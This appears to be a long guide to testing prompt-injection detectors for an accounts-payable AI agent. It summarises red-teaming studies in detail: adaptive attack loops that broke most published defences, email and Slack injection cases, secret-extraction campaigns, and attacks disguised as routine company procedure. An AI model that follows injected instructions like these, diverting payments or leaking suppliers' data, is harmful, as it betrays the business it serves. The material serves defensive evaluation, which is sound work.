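The shop's own incidents are the best source, but it probably has very few, and it may need to separate the attacks in its records from false alarms and security tests. When Uber's analysts reviewed the alerts from the company's agent monitoring system, they labelled 34% true positives, 49% false positives and 17% real but not malicious. Most of the last group came from Uber's own security testers.

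Published incidents are useful mainly for their routes and goals. In one case that Kale and Vishwanath cite, an attacker needed only one email to get internal data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the user didn't have to click a link. In another, someone posted a message in a public Slack channel that made Slack's AI reveal content from private channels. Vendors have certainly studied both, so the shop can keep the route (an outsider's email) and the goal (another supplier's data) but write new text.

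Public benchmarks are an easy source of many attacks, but they can make a product look much better than it is. Uber built its own benchmark of 302 tasks from its security team's experience, public incidents and existing benchmarks. Li and colleagues ran several detectors on that set and on AgentDojo. LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail, caught 37 of 38 attacks on AgentDojo but only 8 of 42 on Uber's set. Uber's own system fell from 38 of 38 to 28 of 42. Part of the drop comes from Uber's wider range of threats, which includes violations of company policy that a prompt-injection detector isn't designed to catch. Even so, a buyer facing the same threats as Uber would have learned little from the AgentDojo score. To avoid attacks already in the vendor's training data, *Gate AI* suggests testing on attack patterns that appeared after the underlying model's training ended.

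Red-team records come from people who were trying hard to succeed. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked 0% of the time on Opus. These models are about a year old, but the pattern matters to a buyer. If the shop's agent runs on a strong model and the trial replays attacks from tests of a weak one, almost none will succeed at the baseline, and the trial will show little about the product.

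The free part of this collection is a poor choice for many buyers because its 95 attacks all worked on Qwen but on none of the closed commercial models. The organisers withheld the text of the stronger attacks for safety, but they offer to run evaluations on the full set.

Generating variants is the easiest way to reach 400. A language model can reword an attack, translate it or fit it to the style of an invoice. The danger is that whoever directs the model knows what the detector looks for. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a 2026 paper on detection techniques, reports a perfect score for its detectors on such a set. It therefore adds a second set of fifty business documents, thirty of them with attacks paraphrased to sound like the surrounding text. The paper calls this only a partial improvement, because the documents still came from a language model's templates. The shop should have someone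 who hasn't seen any product's verdicts write its variants.

A reworded attack may no longer work, so the shop has to try each one several times on the unprotected agent. Many of the competition's attacks failed when the organisers reran them, even on the models they had originally worked against. An attack that works half the time has a 12.5% chance of failing three times in a row, but only about a 3% chance of failing five times.

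### Covering the possibilities

An attack set should vary in at least five ways: the attacker's goal, the entry point, the language, the format and the length. The shop has two goals and might choose five entry points (email text, visible PDF text, hidden PDF text, invoice line items and company descriptions), four languages, three formats and three lengths. That gives 360 combinations, far too many to test properly. A practical compromise is to include each value, such as German or hidden PDF text, in at least 20 of the 200 attacks in each test.

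Format can affect a detector's results even when the words stay the same. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from a fifth to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. The shop should therefore test on the format its agent uses.

Many detectors miss the end of a long input, although some split the text into overlapping pieces and keep the highest score. The shop should place attacks at the beginning, middle and end of long email threads to check whether a product scans only the beginning.

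The set should also include a range of techniques. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) sorts them into three families: text that poses as the developer's instructions, instructions disguised as ordinary input, and pressure on the model through pleas, rewards or threats. Its hardest tests mix several tasks in one prompt. Defences that had done well on older benchmarks showed clear weaknesses on this broader one. The paper also introduces its own defence, so the researchers had a reason to want a test that older defences would fail. Many of the sample attacks only try to make the model print a certain word, but the shop can borrow the techniques and substitute its own goals.

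### Removing near-duplicates

A set of 100 attacks may contain far fewer than 100 different ideas. The competition's organisers removed exact duplicates, then compared the remaining attacks by meaning and found 63 that were almost identical. One person had written all of them from a single template, which worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If a trial replayed all 63, a vendor could block them with one rule and be credited with stopping 63 separate attacks.

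The shop can group attacks that share a template and keep one or two from each group. If it wants to know how well a product handles reworded attacks, it can keep more and report those results separately. It needs to form the groups before dividing the attacks between the default test and the tuned test, and assign each group to only one test. Otherwise, a vendor who studies the logs from the default test will have seen variants of the attacks in the tuned test.

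Automatic matching needs some human help. A text search missed the translated copies in HiveTraceLab's data, as an earlier section described. But an overly strict rule removes too much. When Oblakov and colleagues tried to remove everything that resembled a test case from their training data, they lost too many harmless Russian examples on the same subjects. For much of the data, they instead deleted only exact matches and flagged near matches for review.

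### Disputed labels

People can reasonably disagree about whether a text is an attack. Suppose an invoice includes a request for any AI system that reads it to put the order number in the subject line of its reply. The request is harmless, and the shop might even welcome it. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text directing the agent to do something other than what its user requested, but people could still disagree about whether this request meets that definition.

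AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes a good way to handle such cases, developed for a benchmark of software flaws. Several reviewers judge each sample without seeing each other's answers or the reasoning behind the original label. If they can't settle a disagreement, AWS keeps the label but moves the sample to an unscored pool. This makes the test smaller but keeps a possibly wrong label from affecting the scores. People checked 100 random samples from the scored part and found no errors.

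The shop could ask a clerk and a security engineer to label every case separately, then remove the cases they disagree on. Disputed cases are often the hardest, so removing them makes the test a little too easy, and the shop should report how many it removed. It should settle the labels before it runs any product. If a vendor later proves that a label is wrong, the shop should drop that case for every product.

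### What replay misses

**A live agent may act differently from the recorded one.** In-place replay repeats the tool calls from the original session, but a real agent that reads an attack might call different tools. After a block, it might look for the same information elsewhere and find a second copy of the attack. Recorded sessions also don't change in response to an attack. Mell and colleagues give the example of a recording in which an attack crashes a web server but ordinary requests to the server continue as normal. To address this, the shop can run a sample of the attacks live, several times each, with the fake payment system connected. If the in-place and live results often disagree, the shop needs a larger live sample.

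**Later messages depend on earlier replies.** An attacker might email the agent a harmless question about an unpaid invoice and base the next email on the agent's answer. In a replay, the agent may answer differently, and the recorded second email then refers to something the agent never wrote.

In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a test of how well models keep track of a user's changing requirements. They took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with a simulated user. When they gave the failing model the user's messages from the passing model's conversation, it passed in 45.8% of cases. When they gave the passing model the user's messages from the failing model's conversation, it failed in 54.2% of cases. Replaying the user's messages from a model's own earlier conversation changed the result only 3.6%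 of the time. The scenarios did not involve security, but an attack spread over several messages depends on the agent's replies in the same way.

The remedy is to simulate a correspondent who reacts. In Chen and colleagues' version, a language model interprets the last reply, fixed rules choose the next move, and a language model puts that move into words. Without the rules, the language model often ended the conversation too early or went off topic. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) also found that methods that interact with the model being tested expose the most failures, while one set of fixed conversations had almost stopped exposing any within a year of its release.

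Each product will then receive slightly different messages, so the shop should report these results separately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, recommends stating the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker can see hidden signals from the defence, whether each attempt starts a new conversation, and whether one harmful reply counts as success. A simulated correspondent like this still follows a plan. The next section covers attackers who change their methods to beat a particular product.

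Attacks that once worked become harmless as models and products improve. Mell and colleagues saw the same problem in network security, where testers learn little from running hundreds of old attacks against a server that already has the fixes. They suggested that a handful of recent attacks might suit such a site better. The shop should date each attack, rerun the baseline before every major test, and replace attacks that no longer succeed. The competition's organisers plan to collect new attacks every quarter, which is a reasonable interval for a buyer too.

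**A vendor can learn a set it has seen.** Even an honest vendor may train on the attacks its hosted product missed. Deleting the exact texts afterwards doesn't fully solve this. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that, for benchmarks in general, paraphrases and derived data can remain. The best remedy is to keep some groups of attacks from the vendor until the final test and to write new ones for the next trial. The buyer can also make the set harder to learn. AWS keeps its labels secret and mixes 5,127 unscored samples with the 9,695 that count, so developers can't tell which samples affect their score. If a product does much better on old attacks than on new ones of the same type and difficulty, the vendor has probably tuned it on the old set.

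### Comparing products and testing updates

Replay gives every product identical inputs, so if one product catches an attack and another misses it, the shop knows that the difference didn't come from an easier wording or a shorter email. It can also look at the cases where two products disagree, which are often more informative than the totals. These cases might show, for example, that one product misses every attack in German.

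The same recordings are useful after the purchase for regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. Uber reruns its own benchmark and AgentDojo before it changes a model or prompt in its detection system.

Testers replaying a recorded session have to choose which parts to run again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records each model call, tool call and routing decision, then lets a developer run some of them live and take the rest from the recording. Chawla and Koul tested it on six incidents, including a payout to a substituted bank account. In each incident, an unsafe tool had caused harm, and a corrected version contained a check to prevent it.

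Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the code of the corrected tools to see which the tests would catch. Replaying everything from the recording caught none of them, because the changed tool never ran. Running the tool live caught 51, including every change that let the recorded harmful action through. The other 141 either made no difference in the recorded case or altered only minor details, such as a status label. The agents were simple and their models simulated, so the results support the method but don't show how well it works on a complicated agent.

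For the accounts-payable agent, the choice depends on what has changed:

| What changed? | Take from the recording | Run live |
|---|---|---|
| The security product or its settings | Emails, model outputs and tool outputs | The product |
| The agent's model or prompts | Emails and tool outputs | The model and the product |
| The tool that proposes bank details | Everything before the call to that tool | The tool, and everything after it |

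A new model may request information that isn't in the recording. Chronicle stops with an error if a recorded step happens more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect a change in order alone. When it stops, the shop should run that session live and record it again. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar test for model upgrades. The test gives the new model the old tool outputs and reports how its conclusions at each step compare with the old model's.

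The shop should save the detector's scores as well as its verdicts. If an attack's score falls from 0.97 to 0.55 after an update and the threshold is 0.5, the product still catches it, but a slightly different wording might get through. The regression set should also include ordinary invoices, because an update that catches more attacks may also block more suppliers. Old attacks can stay in the set even when they are too weak to help compare products, since an update could bring an old weakness back. A vendor may update a hosted product without notice, so the shop should run the set every night as well as before its own changes.

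## How does the product hold up against attackers who adapt?

A product that catches all 200 of the shop's recorded attacks may still miss new ones, because whoever wrote the recorded attacks had never seen the product. A criminal who emails the shop can send one version, read the agent's reply, and change whatever didn't work. He needs only one success, and he will tend towards the kinds of text the product handles worst, which may be rare or missing in the recorded attacks. The two tests of Claude Code's auto mode described earlier disagreed for much the same reason.

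In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often prompt injections succeed against web-browsing agents when the attacker adapts. They first tried each injection unchanged, taking most of them from live websites. When an attack failed, a program rewrote it using the agent's response and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. Across 1,024 tasks, the unchanged injections succeeded between 0.49% and 4.00% of the time, depending on the model. With rewriting, attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% against Kimi K2, with five other models in between.

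Having 64 tries instead of one explains only part of that increase. GPT-5.5 followed 0.49% of the unchanged injections, so sending each of them 64 times would have succeeded on at most about 27% of tasks (1 − 0.9951⁶⁴). Rewriting the injections succeeded on 65%.

Tests of detectors often leave out attackers who adapt. *PIDS-Bench*, for example, is explicitly limited to attackers who get no feedback and never change their approach.

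### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of adaptive attacks on defences. It covered twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

All their attacks follow the same loop: propose an attack, score the result, keep the promising candidates, and use them to write new ones. They ran the loop in four ways:

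- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the target model's internal values to calculate which words to change. The researchers found this unreliable and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes an attack, receives a score and tries again, for five rounds per session. Training then adjusts the attacking model to favour what worked. Each case got 32 sessions, and the attacking model could read the method section of the paper that described the defence.
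- **Search.** A language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, and a second model scores each new version from 1 to 10. The search had up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People.** More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They did not try to measure how hard that was.

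Eight of the twelve defences were not conventional detectors. Three rely on prompt wording, for instance by marking which text is trustworthy or repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. Two of these allowed as few as 1% of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but the search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Three others train the model on examples of attacks. The attack success rate against one of them, MetaSecAlign, rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search. The last two rely on a test kept secret from the attacker. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

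The other four defences were detectors like those in the products that the shop is considering. The search received the detector's score and verdict after every attempt. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
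| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

A buyer who only replayed the fixed attack would have given PIGuard a perfect score. PIGuard resisted adaptive attacks better than the other three detectors, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its resistance may come from blocking so much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would still provide their modest protection if they were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

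The results also depend on the model behind the detector. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time both with no detector and with PromptGuard, so PromptGuard added no measurable protection. PIGuard lowered the success rate to 49%.

Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously hostile. They presented the attacker's goal as a routine step that the user's own task required, such as a company procedure. A detector that flagged all such text would also flag a lot of normal office email, including almost everything in an accounts-payable mailbox. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. The researchers still consider detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

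### People against automated search

In the competition, people typed attacks into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. Nobody told them which defence was running, or whether there was one. On the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that people and the automated search both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

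This comparison favours the people because it sets one run of the search against the combined results of everyone who tried. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hires one tester should therefore expect results much closer to the search's 69% than to the crowd's 100%.

The competition also ran each defended scenario without its defence, with some odd results. With a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without Protect AI's detector and 32.5% with it. A detector is unlikely to help attackers that much. More plausibly, participants carried a working attack from one version to the other, or kept resubmitting it with fewer words because shorter attacks earned more points. Either habit would distort a per-submission success rate. A trial therefore has to control how many attempts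 each version gets and which one the testers attack first.

### Defences outside the model

Two studies from 2026 tested defences that don't depend on recognising an attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets into a chatbot's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, reusing those that had come closest to succeeding. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

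After 25 rounds, only the unprotected chatbot had revealed everything, though most of the defended ones had leaked something. With more time, all five of the single defences that relied on a model collapsed:

| Defence | Round in which it collapsed |
|---|---|
| Filter on user messages (fixed patterns plus a language-model classifier) | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
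| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules repeated at the start and end | 277 |

Of the five defences, the filter on user messages is the closest to a commercial detector, and it failed first. The study seems to have run only one long campaign per defence, so the exact order may be luck. The more useful finding is that scores stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped to nearly full disclosure in a single round, so a short test would have given little warning.

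Nothing leaked through an output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions, whether it was used alone or with the other defences. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in total but describe six runs of 5,000 each, so 15,000 may be the figure for each of the two set-ups.

The result is less impressive than it looks because the scoring program, like the filter, searched replies for the exact secrets and for phrases from the instructions. A reply that spelled out a password with spaces between the letters could pass the filter and still count as no leak. The study's advice to verify such filters with tools like Swept AI's comes from Swept AI employees. Even so, this kind of filter suits one of the shop's problems, because it can block any reply containing the bank account number of a supplier other than the recipient, though it can't detect a false account number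 it has never seen.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, an open-source tool that runs outside the model ("out-of-band") and checks each tool call against rules. They argue that researchers have mostly tested such tools on fixed attacks, the same method that had made the twelve earlier defences look strong, and they set out a better testing protocol.

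In the researchers' first run of Progent, on AgentDojo with a small open model, it reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weak point, a language model that can loosen the rules as the agent works. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, the attack was a single handwritten template that took account of how Progent works but didn't change in response to failures. The researchers suspect that making the request sound harmless also made the agent less likely to obey it. One of the three simulated workplaces had no successful attacks even without Progent, so it couldn't test the defence.

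With Progent, the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack (27%, down from 45%) and needed about fifteen times as many language model calls per task. LaunchSafe, the company behind the study, builds its own products on the same principle. Narisetty and colleagues are careful about their conclusion, though, and say the next test is an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow. In the shop's case, that would be a false bank account proposed through the normal form.

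### Stronger automated attackers

People were clearly better attackers than automated systems in autumn 2025, but that may no longer be true. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that the attacks people wrote for Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team therefore built an automated attacker from sixteen agents that share notes and copy one another's best attempts. Each scenario allowed 320 attempts in total.

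Attacks succeeded against the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% by the end of testing. They succeeded in 99% of scenarios against three open-weight models, including Kimi K3. The attacker's goals were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, and models may resist an obviously criminal request more firmly. The researchers had also switched off Google's separate safeguards, so these figures apply to models, not security products.

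Attack success depended heavily on which model ran the attack. In the main comparison, none of the weaker Gemini models broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the success rate rose from 21% with the weakest attacker to 69% with the strongest. A vendor's claim that its product survived automated red-teaming therefore means little unless the vendor also names the attacking model.

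The attacker's memory mattered just as much. Kurakin and colleagues tested their strongest attacker against Gemini 3.8 Flash. With an empty notebook of strategies, the attacker failed in 35% of scenarios. When it could add each success to the notebook for use in later scenarios, it failed in only 5%.

### A protocol for the shop

The shop can use these findings to design a test of its accounts-payable agent with two products that did well in replay. It will need an automated attacker and red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission. The trial agreement should already cover both.

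1. **Fix the goals.** Use the two from the replay tests: a false bank account in the clerk's queue, and a reply that contains another supplier's data. Write ten scenarios for each, with different suppliers, invoices and entry points.

2. **Decide what the attackers know.** Tell them which product they face and give them its public documentation, a description of the agent's tools, and the goal. MELON's drop in resistance once the search knew its design shows how much secrecy can flatter a product. Real attackers can read documentation too.

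3. **Decide what they see.** In the main test, attackers should see only what a supplier would see, which is the agent's reply or silence. In a second, smaller test, show them the detector's score after every attempt. A score tells an attacker whether he is getting closer, while a refusal tells him only that he failed. The second test is realistic because a determined criminal could buy the product, or download it if it is open source, and practise in private.

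4. **Limit attempts and hours.** Give the automated attacker 150 attempts per scenario. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but the newer attacker kept finding successes beyond 150, so the shop should run a few scenarios to 300 or more. With 20 scenarios and three versions of the system (no product and each of the two products), the main test needs at most 9,000 attempts. At 30 seconds each, that is 75 hours of running time, and several copies of the agent can share it.

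5. **Use both people and automation.** Three testers could each spend one day on each version, in a different order, so that every version comes first, second and last once. The automated attacker should run on the strongest model the shop can get. It can keep its notes from one scenario to the next but must start each version with the same notes, or the last product tested will face a better-informed attacker than the first.

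6. **Include the baseline without the product.** Give it the same attempts and hours as the others.

7. **Reset everything between attempts.** Chen and colleagues restored their browser agents' test environment to the same starting point each time and defined success before the first attack. The attacking program could change the injection but not the user's task. The shop should do likewise, since an account number left over from attempt 12 could make attempt 13 look successful.

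8. **Send some attacks unchanged.** Repeat ten of the recorded attacks 150 times each without rewriting them. If they succeed nearly as often as the adapted ones, persistence is doing most of the work and the attacker's cleverness very little.

Human testing is still worth paying for, even if recorded human attacks now fail against the best models, because people notice details of a particular business, such as that the clerk approves everything on the last Friday of the month. Companies that build models evidently agree. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of Gray Swan's competition in April, June, July and August 2026, and describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agents set up as companies actually run them.

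### Checking claimed successes

Automated attackers make thousands of attempts, so a program usually has to decide which ones worked. Where possible, it should simply check what happened. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and in most scenarios added a language model that judged whether the agent's final reply hid the call. A program is enough for the shop's first goal, because it can check whether the false account number is in the clerk's queue. The second goal is harder to check, because a search will find a leaked account number, but a reply that hints at a competitor's prices needs a judge.

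A judge with a low error rate can still badly miscount successful attacks when they are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 attempts succeed. A judge that misses 10% of successes and counts 2% of failures as successes will report nine real successes and about 20 false ones, nearly three times the true number. Someone can read those 29 transcripts in an afternoon. To find the missed successes, the shop can also read a random sample of the attempts the judge marked as failures, plus any it rated as close.

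Adaptive attacks make the problem worse, because the attacker searches for whatever earns a high score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, although this was not a useful test of the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the competition, AgentDojo's automatic scoring also sometimes missed successful attacks, so people reviewed the cases that participants appealed.

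As in the replay tests, the person checking shouldn't know which product was running.

### Success against number of attempts

An attack success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also reported. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. For equally good products, one vendor could report 2% per attempt and another 87% over 100 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens such comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with one treatment to three-year survival with another.

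But real attempts are rarely independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The table compares these results with those expected if the attempts were independent.

| Attempts | If each has a 2% chance | If each has a 4.7% chance | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 38% | 33.6% |
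| 100 | 87% | 99% | 63.0% |

The measured figure at 100 attempts is far below 99%, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. An average success rate of 2% per attempt could mean that attacks succeed 2% of the time in every scenario, or that they always succeed in one scenario out of 50 and never in the rest. In the second case, 100 attempts would achieve no more than one. Attackers who learn as they go can instead raise the success rate over time, as in Deep and colleagues' campaigns, where little happened for dozens of rounds and then everything leaked. The shop should therefore measure success over many attempts rather than calculate it from the first few.

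Here are invented results for the 20 scenarios:

| | No product | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken after 1 attempt | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| After 10 attempts | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| After 50 attempts | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| After 150 attempts | 19 | 14 | 6 |
| Median attempts to first success, all scenarios | 5 | 80 | Over 150 |
| Broken scenarios with an alert before the first success | None | 3 of 14 | 5 of 6 |

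Product X is better against attackers who give up after a few emails, and Product Y is better against persistent ones. A test that stopped after ten attempts would have favoured X, though a gap of two scenarios in 20 could easily be chance.

The median has to include the scenarios that nobody broke. Nasr and colleagues left those out of their median, which is fine for describing successful attacks but can mislead a buyer. Among broken scenarios alone, Y's median might be about 20 attempts and X's about 50, so Y would look weaker even though it stopped more attacks. For the human testers, the shop should record hours to first success in the same way and note which tester succeeded, because one very good tester can account for most of a product's failures.

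The last row may matter most. An attacker who needs 80 attempts has to send 80 emails, and if the product flags the third one, the shop has time to react. But an alert is useful only if somebody reads it, so during the test, alerts should go to the people who would normally receive them. The shop should record when they noticed and what they would have done. Pausing all changes of bank details would delay even an attacker with a hundred addresses, who could soon get around a block on one of them.

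Alerts give no protection against an attacker who practised on his own copy of the product, because he may need to send the shop only one email. So the shop should also take the best attacks from the second test, in which the testers saw scores, and send each one to the protected agent once.

### If every product can be beaten

The shop needs to know which of two products takes more effort to beat, and what the attacker gets for it. Testers can compare the effort by attacking both products with equal budgets, as long as both run at settings that block about the same number of genuine invoices. A vendor could fairly object that any product will fail against unlimited effort, and Nasr and colleagues' results support that premise, but the shop can still use the test to choose between the products.

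Forcing an attacker to make more attempts adds little protection when each attempt takes little effort. Raising the number of emails from 13 to 46 hardly matters to a criminal who can automate them and hopes to divert a $40,000 payment. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about computing power. Some defences, such as encryption, do rely on how much computation an attack needs, but a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented processors isn't one of them. The extra attempts help the shop mainly by giving it more chances to notice the attack.

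The damage from adapted attacks varies a great deal with the attacker's goal. In Chen and colleagues' test, adapted attacks changed Claude Sonnet 5's answer in 41% of the tasks where that was the goal, but succeeded in only 8% of the tasks where the agent had to change something, such as a file or a message. A single success rate for both would not show whether attacks led to misleading summaries or diverted payments.

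The shop can measure the worst case without any prompt injection. A script takes the model's place and proposes the most harmful tool calls it can, such as changing every supplier's bank account, making the largest possible payments, and sending replies full of other suppliers' details. Whatever gets past the product's action rules and the shop's own controls is what an attacker could do after a perfect injection. The test takes about a day to set up, and its result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing attacks.

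Suppose the script gets 300 false account changes into the clerk's queue in an hour. The shop could allow only two changes a day, hold each for 48 hours, and require a phone call to the number already on file for the supplier. If the script now gets two changes through and neither can lead to a payment without that call, the shop can accept the product even though some attacker will eventually beat it.

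This test needs different pass marks from replay. "At most 1 in 100" makes sense for a fixed list but not for an attacker who keeps trying until something works. The shop might instead require that the attacker succeeds within ten attempts in no more than two of the 20 scenarios, that an alert comes before the first success in at least three quarters of all scenarios where the attacker succeeds, and that no successful attack leads to a payment without a phone call. Product X would fail on alerts. Product Y would fail because the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in three scenarios, and the shop would have to decide whether to retest it on new scenarios or consider other products.

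## How much detection is left when the product must answer in time?

The tests described so far count an attack as caught even if the verdict takes a minute. In production, the agent has to wait for each verdict or continue without one. A detector that catches nearly everything in a replay can catch much less when it has a deadline.

### A latency budget for one invoice

A latency budget is the maximum delay that the security check is allowed to add to the application. The example scorecard allowed 5 seconds per invoice, and the shop can work out a limit like that from its busiest hour. Suppose the accounts-payable agent handles one invoice at a time and needs 50 seconds for each. On the last day of the month, 60 invoices arrive in an hour, so the agent has about 10 seconds to spare per invoice. The shop allots half of that to the security product and keeps the rest for days when the model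 is slow.

An agent that talks to customers needs a much tighter time limit, because someone is waiting for the reply. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a product that Uber built for its customer-facing agents. Its target is to finish 90% of checks in under 100 milliseconds.

The shop's 5 seconds must cover all the checks that run one after another. If the agent makes 20 tool calls for an invoice with many line items, and the product inspects every call and every output, that makes 40 checks with 125 milliseconds for each. Here is how one product might use them:

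| Part of the delay | One check | 40 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Network, to the vendor's server and back | 20 ms | 0.8 s |
| Queue, waiting for a free processor | 10 ms | 0.4 s |
| Detector | 60 ms | 2.4 s |
| Policy decision, applying the shop's rules to the score | Under 1 ms | Under 0.04 s |
| Total | About 90 ms | About 3.6 s |

The policy decision takes almost no time if it uses fixed rules. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a paper on agent systems that reorganise themselves while running, timed several rule-based checks at 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds on average. The checks ran in isolation with a simulated model, so the figures cover only the rules.

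The detector's share can grow quickly with long inputs. A detector that accepts 512 tokens at a time has to split a 10,000-token email thread into 20 pieces. At 60 milliseconds each, scoring them one after another takes 1.2 seconds. Scoring them all at once removes most of that delay but briefly needs 20 times the computing capacity. Similarly, if the agent fetches three records at the same time and the product scans them together, the agent waits only for the slowest of the three.

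### Why averages mislead

The p95 and p99 latencies, the delays that 95% and 99% of requests do not exceed, are more useful to a buyer than the average or median that vendors often quote. *Gate AI* reports all four for its own detector: a median of 53 milliseconds, a mean of 104, a p95 of 571 and a p99 of 612. The mean is about twice the median because a small group of requests takes more than ten times as long as the rest.

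A slow group like this matters more when an agent needs many checks. Over 40 independent checks, the chance of getting at least one of the slowest 1% is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. Suppose that 99% of the shop's checks take 90 milliseconds and the other 1% take 2 seconds. The average check then takes 109 milliseconds, which adds 4.4 seconds to the average invoice and is within the budget. But a third of invoices include at least one slow check and are delayed by 5.5 seconds or more, so the product fails a limit that 95% of invoices have to meet.

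Median latency can be an even poorer guide to the slowest requests. *BACGUARD* (2026) tests a guard that stops users of a web application from reaching records they have no right to. The guard settles most requests with quick checks and sends the rest to a language model. In a test with 300 simultaneous requests, 10% of which went to the language model, the median was 27.7 milliseconds, while p95 and p99 were both close to 2 seconds. The system's capacity also fell from 232 requests per second to 42.

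Slow checks in a real system are rarely independent. When a server is overloaded, every check in a session tends to be slow, so fewer invoices are affected than with independent delays, but those invoices wait much longer. The shop should therefore time whole invoices as well as single checks, because multiplying the p95 for a check by 40 doesn't give the p95 for an invoice.

### When the check runs

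Part of the delay disappears if the application doesn't wait for the verdict, but the product can then prevent less.

| When the product checks | Added delay | What it can still prevent | What it is too late for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model runs | The whole check | The model reading the attack, and everything that follows | Nothing, if the product recognises the attack |
| Alongside the model | Only the time by which the check outlasts the model | Tool calls and replies, if the application holds them until the verdict | Sending the text to the model's provider |
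| On streamed output | A short wait for each piece of text | The rest of a harmful answer | Words the reader already has |
| After the event | None | Later steps, such as a payment that hasn't left yet | Whatever the agent has already done |

Arize AI's vendor guide, *Designing Realtime Guardrails*, calls the two ends of this range guardrails and evaluators. A guardrail runs in the request path and can block, while an evaluator measures quality afterwards and never blocks. If a vendor advertises "real-time detection", the buyer should ask which of the two it means.

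Pal and colleagues argue that a blocking check can't run in parallel with the agent, because the agent must not start on a request that the product may reject. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, says however that an application can often hide the delay from an input check by running it before or alongside the main model. The two views are compatible if the application holds back every action until the verdict arrives. This includes actions that only read information, since an agent can leak data through a search query or the address of a web page.

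Streamed output is harder to check, and Artificial Analysis points out that the application may have to buffer text before showing it. If the shop's agent starts a reply with a competitor's account number, a check on the second sentence comes too late. Email avoids this problem because the agent finishes the message before sending it.

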